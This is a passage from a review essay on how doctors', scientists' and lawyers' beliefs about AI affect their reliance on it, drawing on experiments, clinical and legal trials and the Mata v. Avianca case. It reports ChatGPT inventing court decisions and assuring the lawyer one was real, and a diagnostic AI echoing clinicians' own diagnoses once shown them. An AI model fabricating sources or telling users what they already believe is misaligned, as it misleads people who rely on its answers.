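The same imbalance makes the results on behaviour harder to interpret. On the acronym task, participants who had been oversold the model sent more and shorter messages, and their final answers were about twice as close to the model's wording. They may have deferred to a model they thought was brilliant, or kept asking because a weak model gave them bad jokes. The quality of the finished work depended on which model participants used, not on what the researchers had told them about it. GPT-5 did most of the scoring, though human raters checked a sample.

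Morabito and colleagues also looked at what made people change their minds. Whether the model had met a participant's expectations predicted this, as did whether the participant had become more confident working with it. The quality of the participant's work did not. This may help explain Khadpe and colleagues' result. In both experiments people judged the system against what they had expected, but the disappointment was large enough to reverse the ranking in only one of them.

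Other descriptions have affected how far people rely on AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Among 470 participants, those who saw the companion video were more inclined to believe that the models have intentions or remember things. Nine months later, they found the same with 604 new participants, who also used a language model's answers to look up facts. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), seeing an overview of an AI's supposed values before writing with its help made participants rely on it less.

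So beliefs about AI do influence behaviour, at least briefly and among members of the public. Chen and colleagues excluded people with expertise in AI or computer science, and none of these experiments studied professionals doing their own work. Morabito and colleagues also required participants to use the model they were given, so their experiment couldn't measure whether a low opinion of AI stops people from using it at all. In a hospital or law firm, that may be how a low opinion matters most.

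### Inferring ability from a few answers

Professionals also form an idea of a product from the first few things they ask it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people get from those answers to an opinion about everything else. Nobody can test a language model on every question, so people try a few, guess where else it will succeed, and use it there. The performance they get is

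Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)),

added up over all questions x. Here t is 1 if the model f answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of their use that people devote to x, given what they believe about the model.

People decide which questions to give a model based on what they believe it can do, so a better model can lead to worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will assume it can also solve single-variable ones, and will get wrong answers to questions nobody would have given the first model.

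To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered another question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tests in subjects including law, business and mathematics. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change them.

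That program predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate for another question 46 percent of the time, and a right answer 32 percent of the time. The difficulty of the questions also mattered. When a model got a basic question about colour right, people were unlikely to revise their view of its ability in chemistry, but they were more likely to do so when it got the colour question wrong.

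This is a sensible way to judge people, but it can mislead when applied to AI, with its jagged frontier. Suppose a doctor thinks of an AI system as either a strong or a weak colleague, with equal probability, and expects these rates of success:

| Task | Strong colleague | Weak colleague | The AI system in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a dose between units | 99% | 80% | 85% |
| Naming a rare disease from a case description | 80% | 20% | 75% |

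Suppose also that the system's result on one task says nothing about its result on the other. The first thing the doctor sees is a botched conversion. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is dealing with a strong colleague falls from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.05.

She now expects it to name a rare disease correctly only about 23 percent of the time (0.048 × 0.80 + 0.952 × 0.20). If she consults only sources she expects to be right at least half the time, she won't ask it about her next baffling patient, even though it would be right in three cases out of four.

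Her colleague first sees the system name a rare disease. His estimate of the probability that it is like a strong colleague rises to 0.8, so he expects 95.2 percent of its conversions to be correct (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.80). If he double-checks only work he expects to be wrong more than one time in 20, he will stop checking conversions, even though 15 in 100 are wrong.

Both doctors reason correctly from a false assumption about how abilities go together. More experience would correct the assumption, but she has stopped asking and he has stopped checking, so neither is likely to gain that experience.

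Vafa and colleagues then compared people's predicted expectations with eight models' actual answers. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. It scored 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.466. For users who wanted to be 99 percent sure, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392, because its impressive answers had led people to expect too much of it on other questions.

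The gap at the cautious end is small. The expectations came from the researchers' program, which had learned from reactions to single answers, whereas a doctor who has used one product for months has seen hundreds of answers. The models are also several generations old. The study is therefore better evidence of how people generalise than of how badly they would misjudge a current system.

### Physicians rating diagnoses

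Specialists should be better judges of AI answers in their own field because they can recognise a good one. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how physicians rate diagnostic reasoning. Six language models worked through nine clinical cases by questioning a simulated patient, asking for test results and proposing a diagnosis and treatment. Three physicians did the same for each case: a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a doctor from another field. The researchers put all the analyses into a similar style, and 37 other physicians ranked them and scored them on seven qualities.

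Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did best overall, slightly ahead of the senior specialists, and nearly all the models beat the doctors from other fields. The raters agreed only moderately, with agreement between 0.39 and 0.67 depending on the case, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

Xu and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' results on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark that uses real cases and counts how often a model's first diagnosis is exactly right. Physicians generally rated models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but the ratings rose more slowly towards the top. With only six models, the shape of the curve is uncertain, however closely it fits the points, so the slowdown doesn't establish that doctors underrate the best models.

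The physicians also considered qualities that the benchmark doesn't measure. Their rankings depended most on whether an analysis would be acceptable in practice, including whether it was feasible and took account of risks. A logical line of questioning came next, ahead of diagnostic accuracy. The researchers tested this by randomly shuffling the models' scores on one quality at a time. Shuffling the acceptability scores moved the physicians' ranking substantially closer to the benchmark's in 8,065 of 10,000 attempts, compared with 147 for diagnostic accuracy. So a doctor may be less impressed by a model than its benchmark score would suggest because it asked for pointless tests before reaching the right answer.

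The rating screen also showed the physicians a reference diagnosis, so they could see whether an analysis had reached the right answer, which a doctor with a new patient can't do. Their ratings show what doctors value in a diagnostic workup, but not whether they would catch a persuasive mistake.

### Scientists rating research ideas

Research ideas have no reference answer, and nobody has time to carry out thousands of them, so asking scientists to rate them is the practical alternative, as *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) explains. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the research puzzles from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but withheld the papers' hypotheses. The scientists who wrote the papers then each rated five of the models' hypotheses for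 novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they considered less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. In general, a one-point increase in a hypothesis's perceived probability raised their willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as much as a one-point increase in its perceived novelty.

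This could be vanity. It could also be good judgment, because the scientists had already worked on their own hypotheses, so they had evidence about whether similar ones were true and knew how to test them. Either way, choosing AI's ideas like this could make AI seem useful mainly when it agrees with its user. The scientists may also conclude that AI never suggests anything surprising, when they have passed over its surprising suggestions.

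Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses, whatever ratings they gave them. The most cited scientists gave much the same ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability as their colleagues did, so a low opinion of the ideas can't explain their reluctance. They may object to taking ideas from a machine, or they may already have more ideas than they can pursue. Bao and colleagues didn't ask them to rate other people's ideas in the same way, so these scientists might have been just as reluctant to pursue a junior colleague's suggestions.

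Social scientists rated the ideas themselves lowest, finding them less novel, less feasible and less probable than scientists in other fields did, though the differences were small. Bao and colleagues cite some independent support for these doubts from a separate benchmark, on which language models also scored lowest at generating ideas in the social sciences. They suggest, as an interpretation, that AI struggles where researchers hold many competing theories.

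They also found a weakness in all the models, which were much less likely than human authors to propose that an expected effect does not exist. Humans did so in only 0.8 percent of papers, but in 90.6 percent of those cases, none of the models did.

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) estimated the potential impact of AI-generated ideas from how often other researchers had cited papers on similar topics, rather than from personal ratings. The ideas scored 21.3 percent lower on average than papers by people who had built on the same earlier work. Mathematics was the only one of 12 fields without a significant difference. This is weak support for the sceptics, because the method is poor at predicting a single paper's impact. When Tang and Yang tested it on human papers, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' actual citation scores.

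Scientists can't rely on another model to judge whether an AI-generated idea is original. When Bao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate novelty on a nine-point scale, it gave AI-generated hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the human authors' hypotheses 4.36. DeepSeek-R1 also rated the AI's hypotheses higher. A researcher who asks a chatbot whether its own suggestion is original will probably get too favourable an answer.

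The scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI, so their ratings may partly reflect what they already thought of AI. Each model also had only one attempt, without the back-and-forth a researcher normally has with a chatbot. Current systems might do better, particularly if they can run an analysis before suggesting what to study next.

### Does knowing more about AI make people keener to use it?

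*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were usually more receptive to it. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then said how much of four writing assignments they would leave to a chatbot. Students with lower scores would leave more of the work to it. Yet when the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

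Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program writes a love poem are more likely to be awed by it, and awe makes AI attractive. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew more about AI thought it more capable and feared it less, but were slightly less interested in using it. A low opinion of AI's ability can't explain their lower interest.

The link is fairly weak. The proportion of the variation in receptivity that goes with knowledge is

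r² = t² / (t² + df),

where t is the test statistic and df the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of participants. From the published figures, this comes to about 5 percent for the students, 10 percent in a survey of 1,006 Americans and only half a percent in the study of 1,000 people. These are also correlations. Nobody taught a random half of the participants about AI to see whether they lost interest.

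None of the seven studies sampled doctors, lawyers or academics, and the last one gives good reason to doubt that the finding applies to them. In it, Tully and colleagues varied the kind of task. People who knew less were again keener on AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour, but people who knew more were keener on it for tasks that need only logic or computation. Much professional work, such as analysing trial data or comparing two versions of a contract, is closer to the second kind, though comforting a patient's family is closer to the first.

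Professionals' behavior fits the reversal better. In Anthropic's usage records, specialists in AI and machine learning were the heaviest users of its coding agent relative to their numbers. But they also write more code than most researchers, so their knowledge of AI may not be the reason. Bao and colleagues' survey gives a more direct comparison, because they measured how much of each scientist's earlier published work had used or studied AI. Among scientists who rated a hypothesis similarly, those with more of this experience were no more willing to pursue it.

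## Trials of doctors and lawyers working with AI

In late 2023, 50 American doctors each spent an hour diagnosing difficult written cases, and a random half of them could use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored hardly any better than the others, although GPT-4 working alone beat both groups by a wide margin. One of the researchers told the *New York Times* that the doctors had treated the chatbot like a search engine. If that is why they gained so little, the trial is a rare measurement of how much worse professionals perform when they underestimate what AI can do. But later trials suggest that this explanation is at best incomplete.

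### How the doctors were scored

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, used six cases from a pool of 105 based on real patients. These cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. The researchers avoided the simplest and rarest cases and reworded phrases that would have given the answer away, for example by changing "livedo reticularis" to a purple, red, lacy rash. Both groups of doctors could use their ordinary resources, such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference work, but only one group also had ChatGPT Plus, running GPT-4.

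For each case the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded points as follows:

| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses, 1 point each | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis, 2 points each | 6 |
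| Findings that count against each diagnosis, 2 points each | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |
| Total | 19 |

Twelve of the 19 points are for listing evidence and only two are for the final diagnosis, so GPT-4's score of 92 percent is not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly. The scoring also favors GPT-4 because it can fill in every box at length within seconds. The doctors had limited time and took about nine minutes per case, so some of GPT-4's lead may come from thoroughness rather than better diagnosis.

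The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors and between cases, the gap was 2 percentage points, or about 0.4 points out of 19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8 percentage points. This rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being right, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.9 to 4.0. The trial had 50 participants, too few to establish whether GPT-4 helped.

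GPT-4's score on its own is based on 18 answers, three for each case. The researchers got these answers by giving it each full case and a prompt they had refined beforehand. So the trial compared doctors using GPT-4 however they chose with researchers using it in a way they had practised.

Transcripts show that 22 of the 25 doctors given GPT-4 used it, and the transcripts for the other three are missing. Doctors who already used ChatGPT more than once a month gained about 5 points from having GPT-4, while the rest gained nothing. Familiarity may explain the difference, but only nine of the doctors given GPT-4 had used ChatGPT that often, so it could easily be chance.

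### Where the search-engine explanation comes from

Goh and colleagues suggest that the result may reflect how much a language model's output depends on the wording of the prompt. They propose training doctors to write better prompts, or building ready-made prompts into hospital software. The comparison with a search engine comes from Jonathan Chen, a co-author who had looked through the chat logs. He told the *New York Times* that doctors asked directed questions, such as whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer, and that only a fraction realised they could paste in the entire case and ask for a comprehensive answer.

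Another explanation in the same newspaper article, as quoted in the blog post *Diagnosis* (2024), is that doctors often kept their own diagnosis when the chatbot pointed out something that didn't fit it. This has little to do with search engines, since a doctor might know exactly what GPT-4 can do and still prefer her own opinion.

A simple formula shows why the scores cannot tell these explanations apart. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in a share r of cases. In a share g she is wrong but the AI gives her the right answer, and in a share l she is right but the AI gives her a wrong one. If she switches to the AI's answer in a fraction u of the helpful cases and a fraction v of the harmful ones, her accuracy with AI is

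r + u·g − v·l.

A hypothetical doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly. Because she asks the AI narrow questions, it gives her the right diagnosis in only four of the 30 cases she would miss. She accepts half of those diagnoses, which brings her total to 72. An equally accurate colleague pastes every case into the AI and gets the right diagnosis in 20 of the 30 he would miss, but he accepts only one in ten of them and also reaches 72. This assumes that neither doctor gives up a correct answer. Although their results are the same, she needs to learn what the AI can do and he needs a reason to take it seriously.

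Sánchez points out that the trial never tested why GPT-4's advantage did not carry over to the doctors who used it. Independent readers could use the chat logs for a partial test, counting how many doctors pasted in a full case and how often doctors rejected a correct suggestion. These counts might not reveal what doctors believe about the system, since a doctor may ask short questions out of habit, or because she has nine minutes and doesn't want to read a long reply.

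A radiology study offers some support for the idea that doctors give AI too little weight. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model outperformed 78 percent of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's findings too little weight. The model was an image reader rather than a chatbot, so the radiologists' prompting skill is unlikely to be the reason.

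### Pasting in the whole case

Some of the same researchers then built a system that did not rely on doctors working out what to type. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave a version of GPT-4 standing instructions to act as a diagnostic partner. They tested it with 70 clinicians in December 2024 and January 2025, using the same cases and scoring as before. A researcher began each session by showing how to copy the case into the chat.

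Twenty-seven clinicians pasted the case into the AI system and read its analysis before writing their own answers. The other 43 answered first using ordinary resources, then pasted in the case with their answers, and then kept or revised them. The system also produced a table showing where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Clinicians who had answered first saw the table straight away, while the others could choose whether to see it.

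| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Clinicians with the AI as a second opinion | 82% |
| Clinicians with the AI as a first opinion | 85% |

Afterwards, 99 percent said they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning, up from 91 percent before the session. The assisted clinicians did not score significantly below the AI alone, for which Everett and colleagues report scores of 87 and 90 percent in different parts of the paper. Doctors in the earlier trial may have underestimated GPT-4, and correcting that view may have closed the gap between doctor and machine in this trial, but these results are not enough to conclude this.

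But the trial changed what doctors showed the AI, regardless of what they thought of the AI. A clinician who believed GPT-4 was only autocomplete would still have pasted in the case, because she was instructed to, and would have received the same analysis as an enthusiast. In the formula above, g would have risen without any change in her mental model. The clinicians also got a system with special instructions, a critique of their reasoning and a demonstration all at once, so we can't tell which of these helped.

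The 75 percent baseline also has a weakness, because it comes from the answers the second-opinion group gave before consulting the AI. That group's gain from 75 to 82 percent may partly reflect a second look at the case, since nobody took a second look without AI. The comparison for the first-opinion group is better because it is with different people, and participants were assigned to the groups at random. Still, the people who supplied the baseline knew they could revise their answers later, and they had to fit both rounds into the same hour. Their 75 percent is very close to the 74 percent that doctors without AI scored in the earlier trial, so it doesn't look artificially low.

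Everett and colleagues attribute the gain over that trial to tailoring the system for collaboration rather than to a better model, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same both times. That is a fair argument against a better model, but the two groups of doctors also differed. In the earlier trial, 16 percent used ChatGPT at least weekly, whereas 39 percent of these clinicians used generative AI that often. They might have done better than the earlier group even with the ordinary chatbot. The researchers describe their own trial as exploratory and its effects as "hypothesis-generating".

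The rise in openness is also small, about five people if all 70 answered both times. The participants had volunteered for a study of AI, and most were favourable from the start. A clinician could also become more open to AI because the session went well, without understanding any better what the system does or where it fails.

The order of work seemed to affect how clinicians spoke to the system. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answers more often thanked it or praised its thinking, as they might a colleague. Their politeness suggests that a workflow can shape how people see AI, as well as the reverse, though it doesn't prove that they believed the AI was like a colleague. Fourteen of these 43 clinicians typed nothing beyond what the procedure required, but all 14 changed something in their answers after reading the AI's.

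This group would have been wrong to think of the AI as an independent second opinion. The standing instructions quoted in the 2025 preprint told the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's input, but in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them and only 3 percent of the time when it had not. A doctor reassured by the AI's agreement may be hearing her own opinion repeated. She could avoid this by pasting in the case first and her answer later, but only if she knew that her answer might sway the system.

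When clinicians revised their answers after the AI's second opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

### Decisions about treatment

Taking GPT-4 for a search engine apparently did not hold doctors back on a second kind of task, so it may not explain why they were held back in 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial, which ran between November 2023 and April 2024 and recruited from the same three institutions. In it, 92 doctors decided what to do for a patient, for example whether to biopsy a lung nodule at once or to wait and scan again. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0 percent and those without it 35.7 percent, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent, almost the same as the doctors who used it.

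These doctors were not experts in AI. Only 24 percent used it weekly, and the researchers gave them only basic instruction and technical help, as hospitals typically did. The difference was the task. A case has one best diagnosis, so a doctor who accepts a different one from the AI must give up her own, but she can add the AI's suggestions to a treatment plan, such as asking how likely the patient is to return for a scan, without giving up anything. The published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, adds that the researchers revealed each case step by step, which may also have given doctors natural points to consult GPT-4.

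However, the scoring may have favored the AI. Expert panels listed every answer they considered reasonable, and graders gave points for those answers but deducted none for wrong ones. GPT-4 writes long answers, which had an advantage under this scoring. The doctors who used it also spent about two minutes more on each case. Goh and colleagues think that interacting with GPT-4 may have given the doctors a pause to consider the patient's circumstances. If so, part of the benefit could come from taking longer, which a doctor could do without AI.

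Doctors working with AI don't reliably do better than AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis of trials that included both, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. For AI to improve a doctor's performance by much, it has to know things the doctor doesn't, but to do better than the AI, the doctor also has to recognise when it is wrong.

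### Doctors who knew it could do more

Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians think aloud as they worked on two complicated cases involving infections in transplant patients. In 86 percent of the encounters, the clinicians used the model to look up facts such as doses and contraindications. One compared it to a faster UpToDate. In 70 percent, they skimmed the reply for the word or number they wanted, and often stopped reading once they found it.

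This resembles the behaviour that Chen described, although the clinicians had given the model rich details of the case in 82 percent of encounters. Pasting in more information therefore did not by itself lead them to use its reasoning. Some of them knew that the model could reason but limited it on purpose. One said it was capable of deeper analysis than it was showing. Another didn't want it "driving the reasoning" unless asked, and a third kept questions narrow because otherwise the model produced too much text. Someone reading their chat logs could easily have concluded that they took it for a search engine.

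The researchers changed the setup for the last five of the 12 clinicians, telling them to write a note to a specialist, as they would for a real consultation, and use it as the prompt. The note was to summarise the patient and ask a question. These clinicians checked whether the model had identified the main problem, and they also challenged its advice. One objected that it listed assessing the patient's circulation as a step when it should have recommended giving oxygen.

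The change improved the prompt and also gave the AI a new role, since a doctor who writes to a specialist expects a specialist's answer. It may have worked partly by changing how the clinicians pictured the AI. Rahdari and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two setups or score their decisions, so the deeper engagement may not have improved care. But the clinicians did use the language model differently without first being taught how it works.

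### Wrong advice and training

Accepting more of the AI's answers helps only while most of them are right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested what happens when doctors receive wrong recommendations. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

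Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9 percent, and those who received advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference across all six cases was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

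The doctors overrelied on ChatGPT in the sense that they accepted wrong output, but this does not show that they overestimated its usual accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 percent of cases on her own and has learned, correctly, that ChatGPT is right in 90 percent. It is then reasonable for her to rely on it, and she will do badly if someone secretly lowers its accuracy to 50 percent. To show that the doctors trusted ChatGPT too much in ordinary use, researchers would have to test them on the errors it actually makes, at the rate it normally makes them.

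All 44 doctors in the trial had the training, so, as Sánchez observes, the trial could not estimate its effect. The result can be misread as evidence that training fails, but untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has a similar limit. It randomly varied whether 60 trained doctors had access to a language model, so it measured the value of access for trained doctors, not the value of training. A proper test would train a random half of a group of doctors, then give them all the same system, with some correct and some incorrect advice. Good training should make doctors accept more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect advice. A course that only made them more suspicious would make them accept less of both.

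Experience in a field partly protects against being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust them, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have.

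Such deference may have little to do with ideas about AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors received the same incorrect advice but heard that it came either from an AI system or from a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount either way. In the experiments on members of the public, by contrast, the description of a chatbot changed how much people relied on it. Doctors who are unsure may be swayed by an answer from any source that seems competent, whether AI or human.

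One possible solution is for the AI to state how confident it is. Rajpurkar reported that help from AI worked best when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, and that uncertain recommendations made performance worse. He proposed letting AI read the cases it is confident about, leaving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its opinion only when they are in doubt. But the clinicians in Rahdari and colleagues' study disliked seeing confidence expressed as a number. One did not know what to do with 63 percent, because it didn't correspond to any decision they make.

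### Law students

Law students clearly gained from using AI. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had upper-level law students carry out six legal tasks, including drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. They randomly assigned the students to work without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI. o1-preview is an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, while Vincent AI is a legal research tool that bases its answers on sources it retrieves.

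Both o1-preview and Vincent improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by roughly 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and 38 to 115 percent with Vincent. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some invented material. Students using Vincent produced about as much invented material as those working without AI.

The kind of work probably explains part of the contrast with the diagnosis trial. A student who likes the AI's draft of a letter can edit it and hand it in, but a doctor who gets a diagnosis from GPT-4 must decide whether to believe it over her own. Students also have less experience to weigh against an AI's answer than a doctor several years into practice, so the results are weak evidence of how a senior litigator would do with the same tools.

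A practising lawyer would also have to verify more than a student does, because she is liable for the result. If productivity means work completed per hour, a 34 percent gain shortens a one-hour task to about 45 minutes, and a 140 percent gain shortens it to 25. Extra checking would cancel the gain if it took about 15 minutes in the first case or 35 in the second.

A student who had used only o1-preview would have expected Vincent to make things up more often than it did, and one who had used only Vincent might have trusted o1-preview too much.

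### Real patients, newer systems and beliefs

The language-model trials above used written cases, and in the medical ones someone had already selected the relevant facts, which is much of a doctor's work. A real patient may forget to mention a drug, or may mention six symptoms when only one matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by giving doctors an AI's suggestions during simulated consultations. The doctors' top three diagnoses included a correct one in 75 percent of consultations with AI and 65 percent without it. But doctors may be more willing to try the AI's idea when they know the patient is simulated and cannot be harmed.

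Researchers have run large trials of image-reading AI tools with real patients. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. A radiologist can check such a tool by looking at the spot it marks on the image, but checking a diagnosis that a chatbot has argued for in fluent prose takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one independently.

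An hour-long session also can't show what happens to skills over the years. The only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. In the three months after the centres introduced AI into routine use, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of colonoscopies, down from 28.4 percent in the three months before. The comparison wasn't randomized, so different patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the drop.

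The models in these trials are old. The doctors used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the law students used a preview of OpenAI's first reasoning model. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight newer model pipelines on second opinions for published hospital cases, and GPT-5.6-Sol came first on every component, but no doctors made decisions with its help. A stronger model would give the right answer more often, which increases the possible benefit, but it would also give doctors fewer chances to practise catching errors. None of the trials gave a professional an agent that could order a test, file a document or send a message, so they provide evidence about accepting or rejecting advice but very little about supervising a system that acts.

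None of these trials directly measured what participants thought the system was. They recorded experience, openness or satisfaction, and some kept transcripts. Before a trial, researchers could ask doctors how often they expect the AI to reach the right diagnosis from a single question and how often from a complete case. They could then show a random half the AI's actual accuracy on both, and separately require a random half to paste in the complete case. If seeing the AI's accuracy changed doctors' expectations and improved their results when they were free to ask what they liked, the improvement would have come from a better mental model. If only the required pasting helped, hospitals could get most of the benefit by giving the AI the complete case automatically, whatever their doctors believe about it.

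## Two documented cases: invented court citations and the change of mind in mathematics

A judge can ask a lawyer under oath what he thought an AI product was, so court records sometimes show what those trials did not measure. In June 2023 Steven Schwartz, who had practised law in New York for 30 years, testified that he had thought ChatGPT was a "super search engine". It had given him six court decisions that did not exist, and they had ended up in a brief. Schwartz had overestimated ChatGPT. Many mathematicians made the opposite mistake, expecting little from AI in research, and within about two years it had exceeded their expectations.

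### How Schwartz explained the evidence away

Schwartz's client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. As Judge Castel (2023) recounted in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Schwartz's firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its account with another research service, Fastcase, gave it only limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT. According to Weiser and Schweber (2023), in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, he had learned about it from articles and his college-aged children, and believed it had greater reach than the standard databases. That belief made ChatGPT seem like the right tool when his firm's limited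 access led him to look for another one.

His first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing. The reply supported that position but cited no cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and ChatGPT made up decisions to match. A search engine would have returned no results, so someone who thought he was using one could take each result as proof that the case existed.

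Over the next two months he met a good deal of evidence against this belief.

| Date in 2023 | What Schwartz learned | What he made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March or before 25 April (his testimony fits either) | He looked up *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the decisions, and could not find it | He assumed that ChatGPT could not invent a case |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers could not find seven of the decisions in the brief | He thought ChatGPT was "finding that case somewhere", and that it might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access |
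| 11 and 12 April | The judge ordered copies, and Schwartz gathered that the court could not find the cases either | He supplied ChatGPT's excerpts, described as what an "online database" made available |
| By 25 April | He could not find *Zicherman*, a decision that *Varghese* cites | The affidavit he drafted mentioned the gap but did not explain it |
| After 4 May, by his later account | He asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that it was | He first said this had reassured him, then that it had confirmed his suspicions |

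Each explanation was consistent with the belief that ChatGPT was a search engine. A search engine can return a case that is hard to open elsewhere, so on that view a missing case only showed that the other databases were incomplete. But the idea that *Varghese* was unpublished did not fit its citation, which pointed to the Federal Reporter, a series of published decisions. The text was also suspicious, because it began with a woman suing over a death and turned into a man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

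Bayes' rule shows how strong a belief has to be to survive this. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(nobody finds it | invented) / P(nobody finds it | real).

Suppose a lawyer starts out thinking there is one chance in 1,000 that ChatGPT invented the case. A search will never find an invented case, but a limited database might also lack a real one 20 percent of the time. Her failed search multiplies the odds by five, which raises the probability to only 0.5 percent, and she can reasonably ignore that. Opposing lawyers with better databases might miss a real published case one time in 100, so their failure to find it raises the probability to about 33 percent. If the court's failure multiplies the odds by another ten, the probability reaches 83 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, but a lawyer who began with even a slight doubt should have been alarmed by mid-April. One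 who began at exactly zero would stay there however many people searched, and Schwartz's testimony that he "just never thought it could be made up" fits that description.

### Why the judge found bad faith

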